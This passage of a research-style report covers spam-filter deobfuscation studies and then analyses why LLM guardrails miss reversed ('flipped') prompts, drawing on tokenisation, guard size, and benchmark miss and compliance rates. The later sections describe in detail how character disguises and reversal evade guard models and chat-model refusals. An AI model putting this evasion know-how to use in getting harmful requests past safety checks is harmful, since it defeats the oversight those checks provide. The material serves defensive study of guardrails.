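| 0 | Move to "o": 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.05 | 27,000 | 180 |
| \* | Stay at "o": 0.1 × 0.05 | 135 | 0.90 |
| a | Move to "a": 0.9 × 0.9 | 109 | 0.73 |
| n | Move to "n": 0.9 × 0.9 | 89 | 0.59 |

"Loan" scores 150 times as high, mostly because "0" looks more like "o" than like "e", and partly because "loan" is the more common word.

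In the third row, the model could also have reached "o" by a different path, in which "0" was the inserted character and the asterisk stood for "o". Suppose the probability that an inserted character is "0" is 0.02, and the probability that a spammer writes an asterisk for "o" is 0.001. That path scores 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.001 × 1,000,000, or about 1, against 135 for the path in the table, and the algorithm keeps the higher-scoring path. At the end, it follows the stored choices backwards to recover the sequence "l", "o", "o", "a", "n". The second "o" accounts for the asterisk, so the word is "loan".

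With more than 100,000 states, even this method was slow. Lee and Ng made the program about 20 times faster by adding a beam search, which drops unpromising paths early. They give the beam width as 10,000,000. This is far more than the number of states, so it presumably means that the program dropped paths more than 10 million times less likely than the best one. *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* (Lee, 2007), by a different Lee, later reduced the number of states while keeping the accuracy high.

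### How many words the model recovered

In an informal trial, the model decoded 59 of 60 disguised spellings of "viagra" correctly. It turned the other, "viaverga", into "via verge". For the main test, Lee and Ng used 606 lines of real spam kept out of the training data. The model recovered 796 of the 849 disguised words in those lines, or 93.8%. A word can have more than one type of disguise, so the rows overlap.

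| Type of disguise | Example | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted characters | u-n-s-u-s-c-r-i-b-e | 408 of 425 | 96.0% |
| Substituted characters | gre4t pr1ces | 160 of 176 | 90.9% |
| Misspelling | veerrryyy cheeaapp | 268 of 293 | 91.5% |
| Moved or missing spaces | con. tains | 65 of 68 | 95.6% |
| All disguised words | | 796 of 849 | 93.8% |

The similarity measures added little. A version that checked only whether two characters were identical recovered 86.7% of the words, and learning what kinds of characters spammers insert raised this to 93.1%. Adding the pixel comparison and the sound-alike letters raised it to 93.6%. Lee and Ng call that last improvement significant, but it amounts to about four words out of 849.

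The model also damaged words that needed no repair. It got 4,542 of the test's 4,805 words right. Subtracting the disguised words leaves 3,956 ordinary ones, of which it changed 210, or 5.3%. Many errors came from words missing from the dictionary, which the model had to replace with words that were in it: "dieting" became "editing", "corvette" became "corbett" and "teetotalers" became "the totallers". Others came from treating each word separately. In one line, a disguised "we can guarantee" became "the cuban guarantee", which a model that took account of which words usually follow one another would probably have rejected.

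Lee and Ng then added 26 states, one for each letter, so that the model could spell out unknown words from common letter pairs. The damage to ordinary words fell to 3.7%, but recovery of disguised words also fell, from 93.8% to 92.0%, because the model now accepted some misspellings as unknown words. They argued that a spam filter could do without the extra states, because spam words are in the dictionary or easy to add to it, and because they never saw the model turn an unknown harmless word into a spam word. However, all their test lines came from spam, so their results are weak evidence about how the model would handle the letters, invoices and newsletters in legitimate mail.

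Lee and Ng did not run a spam filter on the recovered text, so their 93.8% measures word recovery, not spam detection. They also tested whether a program could skip the decoding and just detect disguised lines, on the assumption that only spammers disguise their words. A classifier using four features, such as the number of unknown words, was right for 70% of lines. Two versions of the hidden Markov model, one for disguised text and one for normal text, reached 84%. Normal email contains typing errors, odd web addresses and smileys, which look much like disguises. Lee and Ng concluded that a filter should decode the text and then judge the content.

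### Why a reversed word defeats the model

The model can substitute, insert and drop characters, but it can only move through a word from the first letter towards the last. To produce "nedrag" from "garden", it would have to emit an "n" at the state for "g", an "e" at the state for "a", and so on, with all six letters wrong. Under the invented numbers above, writing an unrelated letter is 1,800 times less likely than writing the right one, and the path would incur that penalty six times.

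Insertions and deletions do not let the model recover a reversed word. They can only keep letters that appear in the same order in the word and its reversal, which is just one letter if all the letters are different. "Mortgage" keeps three, because "gag" reads the same in both directions, but the other five are still out of place. Other dictionary words may also match the reversed text more closely. "Nedrag" ("garden" reversed) is only one missing letter and one missing space away from "need rag", so the model would probably replace the disguised word with two wrong ones.

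A second tree that stored every word backwards would fill this gap, but Lee and Ng did not build one, and none of the disguises they listed required it. Reversing the order of whole words would hardly affect the model, since it decodes each word without regard to its neighbours. It would recover the words intact but leave them in the wrong order.

### Spam scores before and after the repair

Two later projects connected their repairs to SpamAssassin. *Fighting unicode-obfuscated spam* (Liu and Stamm, 2007) dealt with homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike. It showed that a spammer could easily get past SpamAssassin by randomly replacing characters with homoglyphs, producing many versions of a message that look the same. Liu and Stamm's prototype mapped these versions to a common form, which is canonicalisation in the strict sense, and passed the result to the filter. The prototype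 needed only a table of homoglyphs, and text classifiers use the same basic method today.

*WordAdjust* (Sørensen and Larsen, 2008), a master's thesis at Aalborg University, used the same idea and added two more repairs based on a list of known spam words. For misspellings, the program split words into pairs of adjacent letters. Five of the six pairs in the listed word "replica" also occur in "re\*plica", at most one place from their original position. When enough pairs matched, the program put the listed word into the message.

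To recover scrambled words, Sørensen and Larsen's program compared words by their length and letters, ignoring the letters' order. This crude test would also catch reversed words, which neither ReplaceTags nor Lee and Ng's model can do, although Sørensen and Larsen did not try any. For example, the program would change "acilper" to "replica" because both have the same seven letters. It would also change "caliper" to "replica", so SpamAssassin would receive a legitimate message about a caliper as one about a replica.

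One spam email about replica watches, disguised with look-alike letters, scored 2.6 points, all of them for an invalid message number. Repairing the letters triggered three more rules, about replicas and watches, and raised the score to 11.

Sørensen and Larsen then took 150 spam emails that contained listed words, disguised those words, and compared scores before and after the repair. They switched off SpamAssassin's online checks, such as lists of known spam servers, to isolate the effect of the text. The average score rose by 2.9 points, or 56.3%, for both look-alike letters and scrambling, and by 2.7 points, or 51.8%, for misspelling. These tests favoured the program because it undid disguises that Sørensen and Larsen had created themselves, using the same table of look-alikes for both disguise and repair in the look-alike test. Based on these figures, the average score before the repair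 was about 5.2, already slightly above the limit of 5, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the filter caught more spam.

Their last test comes closer to measuring a detection rate. They collected 100 real spam emails that had scored below 5 and ran the program on them without adding any disguises. Ten then scored above 5. Two more sets of 100 gave 8 and 12, so the program helped SpamAssassin catch 30 of the 300 emails it had missed. The other 270 still got through, either because they contained no disguised words, the program failed to restore those words, or the restored words added too few points.

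All 300 emails were spam, so the test could not measure the false-positive rate, and a wrong correction could count as a success. For example, if the program had changed a harmless "caliper" into "replica" and pushed the score above 5, the email would have counted as caught.

Combined disguises were harder to undo. When Sørensen and Larsen scrambled words and also replaced letters with look-alikes, repairing the look-alikes alone left the average score unchanged. The score rose only once the program also unscrambled the words. The program could not restore words that were both scrambled and misspelled. An extra character changes a word's length, so the scrambling test fails, and scrambling breaks up the letter pairs used in the misspelling test. In real spam, they also found a disguise they had not prepared for, in which some senders left out the spaces and capitalised each new word, as in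 "buyCheapWatchesHere". Neither SpamAssassin nor WordAdjust recognised these words.

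## Did normalisation defeat obfuscated spam?

In 2008, Cormack called spam filters "remarkably effective", although spammers were still disguising their words. Normalisation helped, but there is little direct evidence of how much. Filters also gained other defences in those years, most of which were not designed to recover the original words.

Ordinary text normalisation seems to have made little difference. Cormack's review reports no consistent benefit from ignoring capital letters or from stemming, which reduces words such as "lending" and "lends" to a common root. But these steps deal with variation in honest writing, so the finding is weak evidence about whether undoing deliberate disguises helps.

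### The cost of decoding every message

The decoder built by Lee and Ng could process 240 characters a second. An email of 2,000 characters would therefore take 8.3 seconds. According to Sharma and Lewis, who worked for the email security company Proofpoint, filters for large organisations handled tens of millions of emails a day. Ten million would need

10,000,000 × 8.33 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 965 machines

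running without pause, and more at busy times, because email does not arrive evenly. Before Lee and Ng sped the program up, it managed only about 10 characters a second, which would have required more than 23,000 machines.

According to Cormack, a delay of two seconds per message may be acceptable on a server with 100 users but not on one with 100,000.

A provider could use fewer machines by decoding only the messages that its other tests left undecided. If those made up 5% of the mail, 48 machines would be enough. Computers have also become much faster since 2005. The calculation applies only to decoders like Lee and Ng's, since looking up homoglyphs in a table or removing HTML comments takes far less computation. The computation required was therefore an obstacle only to the most flexible kind of normalisation.

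### Treating the disguise as evidence

Sharma and Lewis decided to detect disguised words without decoding them. The slides for their 2006 conference talk, Sharma and Lewis, *Exploiting Spammer's Tactics of Obfuscations for Better Corporate Level Spam Filtering*, describe the method. It started from a list of about 800 words that spammers often disguised. For each word in an email, the program recorded five things:

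- the number of characters that were neither letters nor digits
- the number of digits inside the word
- the word's length
- whether it appeared in a dictionary of 12,000 common words
- its similarity to the closest word on the list.

The program calculated similarity as

shared letters ÷ (letters in word A + letters in word B − shared letters)

"Mrogtgae" shares all eight of its letters with "mortgage", so it scores 8 ÷ (8 + 8 − 8), or 1. "Mortal" shares five and scores 5 ÷ (6 + 8 − 5), or 0.56. Letter order does not affect the score, so the reversed word "egagtrom" would also score 1, although Sharma and Lewis do not mention reversal. The dictionary check could avoid the mistake that Sørensen and Larsen's program would have made with "caliper", if the dictionary contains that word.

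Sharma and Lewis trained the detector on 67,907 disguised words collected by hand and 250,000 ordinary words from legitimate email. They compared six learning methods. The best, logistic regression, labelled 96.8% of words correctly. Labelling every word as ordinary would have been correct for 79% of the collection.

Lee and Ng's best detector had classified only 84% of lines correctly, but it looked for any disguise, whereas Sharma and Lewis looked only for disguised versions of words on a list of those spammers had a reason to hide. Somebody has to maintain that list, though, and it leaves out words of four letters or fewer.

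An accuracy of 96.8% would still be too low if one suspicious word were enough to mark an email as spam. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary words, a 200-word email would contain two false alarms on average. Sharma and Lewis therefore gave the detector's result to the main spam filter as one more piece of evidence, and the filter learned during training how much weight to give it.

They tested the combination on 400,000 spam messages and 112,000 legitimate ones. Adding the detector halved the amount of missed spam with almost no increase in false positives, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points, or 0.2 according to the talk's abstract. A 0.3-point gain on 512,000 messages means about 1,500 more were classified correctly, so the filter must have missed about 3,000 spam messages without the detector, which means it was already catching more than 99% of the spam.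 These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they suggest that catching spam rarely depended on recognising disguised words.

The method works because honest senders seldom disguise words. Someone with a real question about a mortgage has no reason to write "m0rtg4ge". The detector only needs to recognise that the spammer disguised a word, even if it misidentifies the word.

### Classifying characters instead of words

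A filter that doesn't divide messages into words is harder to confuse with misspelled or split words. *Fighting spam with data compression models* (Bratko, 2006) describes such a filter, based on file compression. Compression programs estimate how probable each character is so that they can give shorter codes to more probable characters. Bratko trained one compression model on spam and another on legitimate email. The filter classifies a new message as spam if the spam model gives it the higher probability, after adjusting for how common spam is.

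Each model multiplies the probabilities of the individual characters, given up to six characters before each one. It uses the longest preceding stretch that it has seen in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "m0rt" appears eight times in the training spam, followed seven times by "g" and once by "9". The model takes half an occurrence off each count:

probability of "g": 6.5 ÷ 8 = 81%

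probability of "9": 0.5 ÷ 8 = 6%

The model reserves the remaining 12.5% for characters that have never followed "m0rt". It divides this share according to what usually follows "0rt", and then even shorter strings if necessary.

If "m0rt" and "0rt" never appear in the legitimate email, the second model has to rely on what follows "rt". If "g" follows "rt" 2% of the time, that one letter makes the message about 40 times more likely to be spam.

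The spam model can also recognise part of a new spelling, such as "m0rtgagge", because most of it appears in "m0rtgage", which the model has already seen. Reversed words are harder to recognise. "Lenders" and "srednel" share no three-letter sequence, so the model would learn little about the reversed form from the ordinary one.

Bratko's institute entered the filter in a 2005 evaluation at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). The filters classified 318,482 messages in chronological order, about 113,000 of them spam, and were told the correct answer after each guess. The table shows the results for four filters. The second column gives the chance that a filter rates a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message.

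| Filter | Chance of ranking a pair wrongly | Spam missed at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Spam missed at a 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bratko's compression filter | 0.051% | 3.78% | 19.81% |
| CRM114 | 0.115% | 3.46% | 29.30% |
| DBACL | 0.132% | 6.75% | 25.84% |
| SpamBayes | 0.172% | 9.10% | 77.77% |

The compression filter ranked best overall, though CRM114 missed slightly less spam at the 0.1% rate. The test included all kinds of spam, so it did not measure how well the filter detected disguised spam in particular. But it showed that a filter could match or beat the leading word-based ones without first restoring the words.

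### Judging the sender and the links

A spammer can freely respell a word, but a link has to lead to a working website. Cormack reproduces SpamAssassin's report on a message with a link to a domain that imitated "westernunion", with two v's in place of the "w". The message scored 10.2 points, about twice the spam threshold. It got 7.1 of those points because the domain was on two public blocklists. The filter's word classifier put the probability of spam at 52% and added no points.

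The two v's might fool a reader, but a blocklist only has to match the address exactly as the spammer wrote it, so the spammer needs a new domain to escape the list.

Filters can judge the sender in a similar way. Some organisations run decoy email addresses and publish lists of the computers that send spam to those addresses. Filters can check these lists as each message arrives. Another method, greylisting, temporarily rejects a message and accepts it if the sending computer tries again. Cormack cites estimates that up to 80% of spammers did not retry. Neither method depends on the message's wording, so disguising the wording does not affect them.

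Collaborative filters pool users' reports, so once a few people have marked a message as spam, the filter can block other copies. Spammers respond by making each copy slightly different. The filter then has to recognise near-identical messages, which is close to the problem canonicalisation is meant to solve.

Spammers can get around these checks too, for instance by sending from newly hijacked computers, but that takes more effort than changing a spelling. According to Cormack, spammers routinely installed SpamAssassin and tested their messages against it, so they could keep rewording a message until it passed.

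Neither Cormack nor Grooten gives a figure for how much filtering depends on this kind of evidence rather than on the wording. A guardrail that receives only the text of a prompt has no such evidence, so it has to rely on the wording much more than a spam filter does.

### Text in images

Spammers also hid words from text filters by putting them in attached pictures. Filter developers responded with optical character recognition (OCR), a form of normalisation that converts a picture of text back into text. One OCR add-on for SpamAssassin searched the extracted text for listed keywords and added 3 points to the email's spam score if it found any.

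In *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007) measured how much this helped. They took 1,779 spam emails from their own mailboxes and replaced the pictures with ones they had made to imitate three disguises in real spam: random colours, uneven letters over coloured shapes, and thin lines that cut through the text. At full strength, all three were still readable to people, but the OCR add-on recognised about 66% of the pictures with uneven letters and none of the others. With all its other tests switched on, SpamAssassin still caught between 75% and 90% of the emails that got past the add-on.

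They then tested the emails with their original pictures, along with 253 more that had several pictures each.

| SpamAssassin's settings | Spam caught |
|---|---|
| No OCR, word classifier or online checks | 31.6% |
| Word classifier and online checks, no OCR | 80.8% |
| Word classifier, online checks and OCR | 86.8% |

Recovering the text added 6 percentage points, while the word classifier and the online checks together added 49. It is unclear which of those two mattered more, because the online checks did better than the classifier in the test with artificial pictures but worse in the test with real ones, even though most of the emails were the same. Both tests used only spam, so they could not measure false positives.

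Biggio and colleagues recommended looking for signs that a spammer had deliberately obscured the text, much as Sharma and Lewis did with disguised words. They also suggested using OCR only on emails that the other tests had not caught, because it takes a lot of computation.

### Hidden letters and reversed sentences

Spammers also continued to hide text in the body of their emails. In *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden text in 984 spam emails sent between 2003 and 2018. They extracted the words from each email's source, as a simple filter might, and used OCR on a screenshot of the email in a browser to find the words a recipient would have seen. They then examined the differences by hand.

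Of the 984 emails, 370 contained hidden text. In 186 of these, hidden characters broke up words that might have alerted a filter. The sample cannot be used to estimate how common the trick was, because Betts and colleagues chose it to cover a wide range of years, lengths and degrees of difference between the two versions.

One of their examples, from August 2004, begins "Hello dear home owner" and has extra letters one pixel high inside its words. Lee and Ng's "cuban guarantee" came from an almost identical message, in which "owner" appears as "owpyner". If its extra letters were also one pixel high, the recipient saw an ordinary sentence, and a filter that ignored tiny text could have recovered that sentence without a statistical model, probably with fewer mistakes.

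Working out what a recipient sees can be hard. White text is invisible on a white background but readable on a red one, and an email can set the text and background colours in different places. The most reliable solution is to display the message and read it with optical character recognition (OCR), which Betts and colleagues think may be too slow for live filtering.

Reversed text also came back in the 2014 phishing email. A spammer still thought it worth trying, which suggests that some filters did not apply Unicode's procedure for ordering characters. That procedure would have undone the reversal.

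### Text-message scams

Recent research shows that disguises still work on text-message filters that do nothing about them. Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, tested five classifiers on English and Swahili messages. Smishing is phishing by text message. The table gives each classifier's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged messages that are scams and has a maximum of 1. The last two columns cover the heaviest disguises.

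| Classifier | No disguise | Characters disguised | Spacing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (word-based) | 0.941 | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| XGBoost (word-based) | 0.895 | 0.011 | 0.077 |
| CNN+BiLSTM (neural network, word-based) | 0.897 | 0.460 | 0.250 |
| mBERT (language model) | 0.943 | 0.800 | 0.639 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (language model) | 0.957 | 0.734 | 0.621 |

The two language models did much better, probably because they divide unfamiliar words into fragments and can still recognise some of them. Their test was also harder. Random changes had lowered their scores by less than 3%, so Chiuseni and colleagues disguised the words that seemed to influence the models most. Changes to the spacing still lowered their scores by about a third.

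The exact figures are uncertain because the test set contained only about 71 scam messages and an LLM generated the disguises. Chiuseni and colleagues suggest Unicode normalisation as a defence but did not test it.

### How much credit normalisation deserves

Normalisation deserves the most credit where a filter could work out exactly what the recipient saw. The decline of HTML comments in spam in 2003 and 2004 fits this view. Spammers may have given up the trick because filters could undo it, though they may have had other reasons.

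The evidence is weaker where the filter had to guess the intended word. Sørensen and Larsen's repairs caught a tenth of the spam that SpamAssassin had missed, but the researchers had switched off SpamAssassin's online checks, which might have caught some of the same messages. In Biggio and colleagues' test, OCR added 6 points while the filter's other checks were running, which is better evidence that it caught spam the others missed. But that result applies only to pictures.

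None of these studies ran a complete filter with and without text normalisation on the same mix of spam and legitimate email. It is therefore unknown how much of the filters' overall success came from normalisation, or how many legitimate messages it caused them to block.

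## Why can a guardrail miss flipped text that the chat model can read?

*FlipAttack* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 98% of flipped prompts passed five guard models in tests from 2024. Most guards share their basic design with the chat models they protect, and reversing the text changes both models' input tokens in one of two ways.

### What reversal does to tokens

Most language models split text into subword tokens. One widely used method starts with single characters and joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large collection of text, then repeats this many thousands of times. The tokeniser applies the same joins, in the same order, to new text.

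Suppose the list of joins includes these five:

e + n → en

a + r → ar

d + en → den

g + ar → gar

gar + den → garden

The joins turn the six letters of "garden" into one token. In "nedrag", no "e" comes directly before an "n" and no "a" directly before an "r", so none of the joins applies and the six letters stay separate. A real tokeniser also has joins for many short fragments, and might produce "ned" and "rag". Those fragments have their own associations from the training text, but hardly any with gardening.

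The table shows how a tokeniser might divide the garden sentence and its three flips. The exact fragments differ from one tokeniser to another.

| Version | Possible tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Original | please · water · the · garden · tomorrow | 5 |
| Word order reversed | tomorrow · garden · the · water · please | 5 |
| Letters reversed within each word | es · ael · p · ret · aw · e · ht · ned · rag · wor · rom · ot | 12 |
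| All characters reversed | wor · rom · ot · ned · rag · e · ht · ret · aw · es · ael · p | 12 |

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) measured how finely tokenisers split unfamiliar letter sequences. With the tokenisers of several open models, English dictionary words averaged 3.17 characters per token, and random strings of the same lengths averaged 1.89. At 1.89 characters per token, the 28 letters of the garden sentence would take about 15 tokens. Reversed English is not random, so it may split into somewhat fewer tokens.

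Fragmentation explains only the two flips that reverse letters. Reversing the word order changes the context of each token but leaves the tokens themselves almost the same. (In many tokenisers, a token includes the space before the word, so "please" and "tomorrow" change slightly when they swap ends.) A language model uses that context to interpret each token. In "please water the garden", it can recognise "water" as a verb, but the reversed sentence ends with "the water please", which looks more like a request for a drink.

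Reversing word order leaves each word intact, so a guard that reacts to individual words can still use all of them. Guards therefore probably miss reversed word order less often than reversed letters.

### Why the chat model has the advantage

The chat model receives similar fragments, so tokenisation alone cannot explain the gap. One advantage of a chat model is that it can work in steps. Given "nedrag", it can write out the letters n, e, d, r, a, g, reverse them, and join them into "garden". Everything it writes becomes part of the input for the next step.

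Many guards can't work through flipped text in writing before they classify it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guard for Russian and English that produces a single token, meaning either "safe" or "unsafe", so it would have to connect "ned" and "rag" to gardening within one pass through the network. This design makes the guard fast. Its median delay was 14.3 milliseconds in the developers' test, while the slowest of the 15 guards they compared took 243 milliseconds. Some newer guards can reason about a prompt in writing, but that takes longer, and a guard has to check every prompt.

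A chat model also follows instructions, so if a user explains in plain English that a passage is written backwards, the model can act on the explanation. The guard receives the same explanation, but it was trained to label prompts, not to follow instructions about how to read them.

Guards also tend to be smaller than chat models. Those in Oblakov and colleagues' comparison had between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, while large open chat models have hundreds of billions. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes an even smaller Polish guard, with 124 million parameters, trained on 26,248 texts. Most of those texts were statements, whereas the prompts in its main test were instructions, so the developers had to generate extra training prompts in that style. Reversed spelling is likely to be much further from such a guard's training data than ordinary instructions were.

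### How well language models handle letters

To reverse a word, a model has to identify the letters in the word's tokens and then produce them in the opposite order. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) tested the first step by having models spell out single tokens. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% exactly right, while Amber 6.7B managed only 58.9%. All the models did best on the first letter and worse on later ones, which is a disadvantage for reversal because a reversed word starts with its last letter.

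A model can know which letters a token contains and still be unable to reverse a word. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) compared two models with 816 million parameters, one of which received extra information about the letters in each token. That model was better at finding the letter at a given position, but both models failed to spell any of 100 ordinary words backwards.

Tokens seem to cause much of the difficulty. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compared subword models with models that read text byte by byte, which for English means letter by letter. At 3 billion parameters, the subword model swapped letters correctly 18% of the time and the byte model 100%. Even a byte model with 200 million parameters scored 99.5%. However, nearly all guards and chat models use subword tokens.

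Larger subword models are better at counting characters. In Larni and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters counted the characters in a string correctly 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% of the time. Older small models can be much worse. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families performed close to chance at counting how often a letter occurs in a word.

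In Larni and colleagues' benchmark, the task closest to reversal is recognising palindromes, because the model has to compare a word with its mirror image. Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2% of the time when it answered directly, but only 88.6% when it reasoned first. Reasoning did seem to help models with counting. For English words of six or more tokens, accuracy was 46.2% without reasoning and 75% with it, although the two figures come from partly different sets of models.

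Their results also suggest that fragmentation can help the chat model. Of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference, the models did better on random strings than on English in 23. Larni and colleagues attribute most of this to shorter tokens, which make individual letters easier to tell apart. If the same applies to reversed words, the fragments that hide a word's meaning from a guard could make it easier for a chat model to spell the word out and reverse it.

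There seem to be no recent published scores for how well the leading chat models reverse whole sentences. However, these models are much more capable than the ones in the tests above, and many can run code, which can reverse a text of any length in one line without error. Reversed letters are therefore unlikely to be much of an obstacle to them. Reversed word order should be even easier to undo, since this does not depend on spelling.

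### What tests of newer guards have measured

The 98% figure also may not apply to guardrail classifiers released in 2025 or 2026, because nobody seems to have published a test of flipped text on them. A 2026 comparison by Hong and colleagues included flipping among its 20 ways of rewriting or attacking a prompt, but none of the nine defences it tested was a separately trained guardrail classifier.

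The closest evidence comes from other disguises. Oblakov and colleagues disguised 345 harmful requests in Russian and 450 harmless ones on related topics, each in eight ways. The disguises they name include Latin letters in place of Russian ones, inserted symbols, random capitals and informal rewording, but not reversal. The table shows results for seven of the 15 guards. "Missed" is the share of harmful requests that a guard labelled safe.

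| Guard | Parameters | Missed, plain | Missed, disguised | False positives, plain | False positives, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 9% | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
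| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Twelve of the 15 guards missed more harmful requests when the requests were disguised. Within the Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard families, the larger versions missed fewer, which is consistent with size helping a model read disguised text. The three Llama Guard models missed fewer disguised requests than plain ones but also flagged more harmless ones, which suggests that odd spelling alone made them more likely to flag a request.

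These rates are far below 98%, but they do not show that newer guards can read flipped text. Some of the disguises were as mild as writing everything in capitals. HiveTraceGuard-Pro also had an advantage, because its developers wrote the test and trained the guard on five of the eight disguises.

One of the harsher disguises better suggests how reversed letters might affect a guardrail. It imitates someone typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, so each letter comes out as whatever else is on that key. Like reversal, this leaves hardly any familiar words but loses little or no information. An early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this disguise. It had trained on a slightly different form, in which a few letters became different symbols. After the developers made the two forms match and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. The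 early version had apparently learned particular substitutions rather than a general ability to decode them. Even the final version wrongly flagged 26.2% of harmless requests in this disguise, compared with 1.6% of plain ones.

*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested 12 language models as moderators of Chinese text and found that altering the written forms of characters lowered the models' accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

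### The chat model may still refuse

A flipped prompt that passes the guard leads to a harmful answer only if the chat model understands the request and agrees to it. Once it has worked out what the text says, its own safety training may lead it to refuse, as it might have done with the plain version. The chance of a harmful answer is

chance that the guard misses the prompt × chance that the chat model then understands it × chance that it then complies.

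To take invented figures, if the guard misses 98% of flipped harmful prompts, and the chat model understands 90% of those and complies with 5% of the ones it understands, then about 4.4% of flipped harmful prompts (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.05) get past the guard and the model complies with them.

Chat models vary widely in how often they give harmful answers to altered requests. Hong and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to 11 chat models, first plainly and then after applying each of 16 methods, including flipping. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to none of the plain requests and to an average of 4.7% across the 16 methods. Across the six commercially hosted models, the average rose from 10.3% for plain requests to 26.5% with the methods applied.

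The study also shows that a low rate of harmful answers can be misleading. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but only 24.8% of the altered ones, though it had not become safer. In some of the cases that Hong and colleagues examined, a model answered the plain request but could not understand the rewritten one. They counted how often a request got a harmful answer in its plain form and a harmless one after rewriting. With the methods that transform the text, including flipping, this happened 24.1% of the time for the five small open models and 4.7% for the hosted ones. As models get better at reading altered text, they lose this accidental protection and depend more on the guard and on their own refusals.

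A guard and a chat model can also miss the same harmful requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested this with 647 harmful requests, each worded at three levels of bluntness. At the softest level, the chat model answered 340 of them. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of those and about a quarter of the requests that the chat model refused. The other three guards were also better at catching requests that the model refused.

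These requests differed in wording and had no disguised letters, so the result may not carry over to flipped text. But the second and third factors in the formula still have to be measured on prompts that the guard missed, because a refusal rate measured on all harmful prompts could make the combined system look safer than it is.

### Reversed word order as a test of refusal

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) used reversed word order to test a method for restoring refusals. People often specialise a language model by downloading an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for a field such as medicine or law. If the adapter's training included no examples of refusing, the combined model may answer harmful requests. The researchers trained a program on pairs of adapters, one made with safety examples and one without. The program estimates how to change a new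 adapter's weights so that the model refuses such requests.

They tested the repair on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and SecureBreak, judged whether the models' answers were harmful, and a keyword check looked for refusals. All three scored only the answers, so they don't measure whether a guard would have flagged the reversed prompt.

| Prompts | Adapter | Harmful according to Llama Guard 3 | Harmful according to SecureBreak | No refusal found |
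|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Original | 67.1% | 55.3% | 86.8% |
| Plain | Repaired | 12.2% | 11.5% | 16.3% |
| Word order reversed | Original | 88.9% | 57.0% | 88.1% |
| Word order reversed | Repaired | 32.7% | 29.0% | 28.2% |

With the original adapters, the models gave harmful answers to reversed prompts at least as often as to plain ones, so they evidently understood many of the reversed prompts. The repair greatly reduced harmful answers to both kinds, but reversed prompts were still 1.7 to 2.7 times as likely as plain ones to get past it, depending on the measure.

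In a second count, the unrepaired models answered 4,226 of 4,800 reversed prompts without refusing, and the repaired models refused 48.8% of those 4,226. The repaired models therefore failed to refuse at least 45% of all 4,800 prompts, well above the 28.2% average in the table, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Arazzi and colleagues also measured a signal inside the models that is associated with refusing. They compared the average internal activity produced by harmful and harmless questions, then measured how strongly a given prompt pushed the activity in the "harmful" direction. Reversing the word order of harmful prompts lowered the signal from 45.0 to 34.2, and the repair raised it to 51.2. A guard might lose part of its own signal in the same way, but the experiment did not include one. It also started from models with no safety training of their own, so it is weak evidence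 of how often a commercial chat model would refuse a flipped request.

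## How well does character clean-up work in today's text classifiers?

Many neural text classifiers now use the character repairs that spam filters used. Before the classifier reads a text, a program replaces look-alike characters with the letters they imitate, deletes invisible characters, fixes odd spacing and turns digits back into letters. Several 2026 studies tested this clean-up, mostly on classifiers that detect AI-written text. The clean-up undid most of the harm these disguises cause, but it cannot restore the order of flipped text.

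### The steps of a clean-up pipeline

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, describe a five-step pipeline for a detector of AI-written text. The table shows the steps in order.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replace look-alike letters, using a table | wаter, with a Cyrillic "а" | water |
| 2. Replace typographic symbols with plain ones | “garden” | "garden" |
| 3. Break characters into simpler ones and remove accents | gárdèn | garden |
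| 4. Delete invisible format characters | gar[zero-width space]den | garden |
| 5. Shorten each run of spaces to one space | water[three spaces]the | water the |

The clean-up for Baszta, the Polish safety classifier built by Górski and colleagues, also replaces look-alike letters. It then repairs spaced-out words ("g a r d e n"), repeated letters ("gaaarden") and digits in place of letters ("g4rden").

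Converting digits to letters needs care because most digits are just parts of numbers. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), which describes a classifier of toxic messages in game chat, uses eight substitutions, including "1" to "i" and "5" to "s". If they were applied to every digit, they would turn "water 15 plants" into "water is plants". Górski and colleagues' program therefore leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses alone. A rule that converted digits only next to letters would still turn "mp3" into "mpe".

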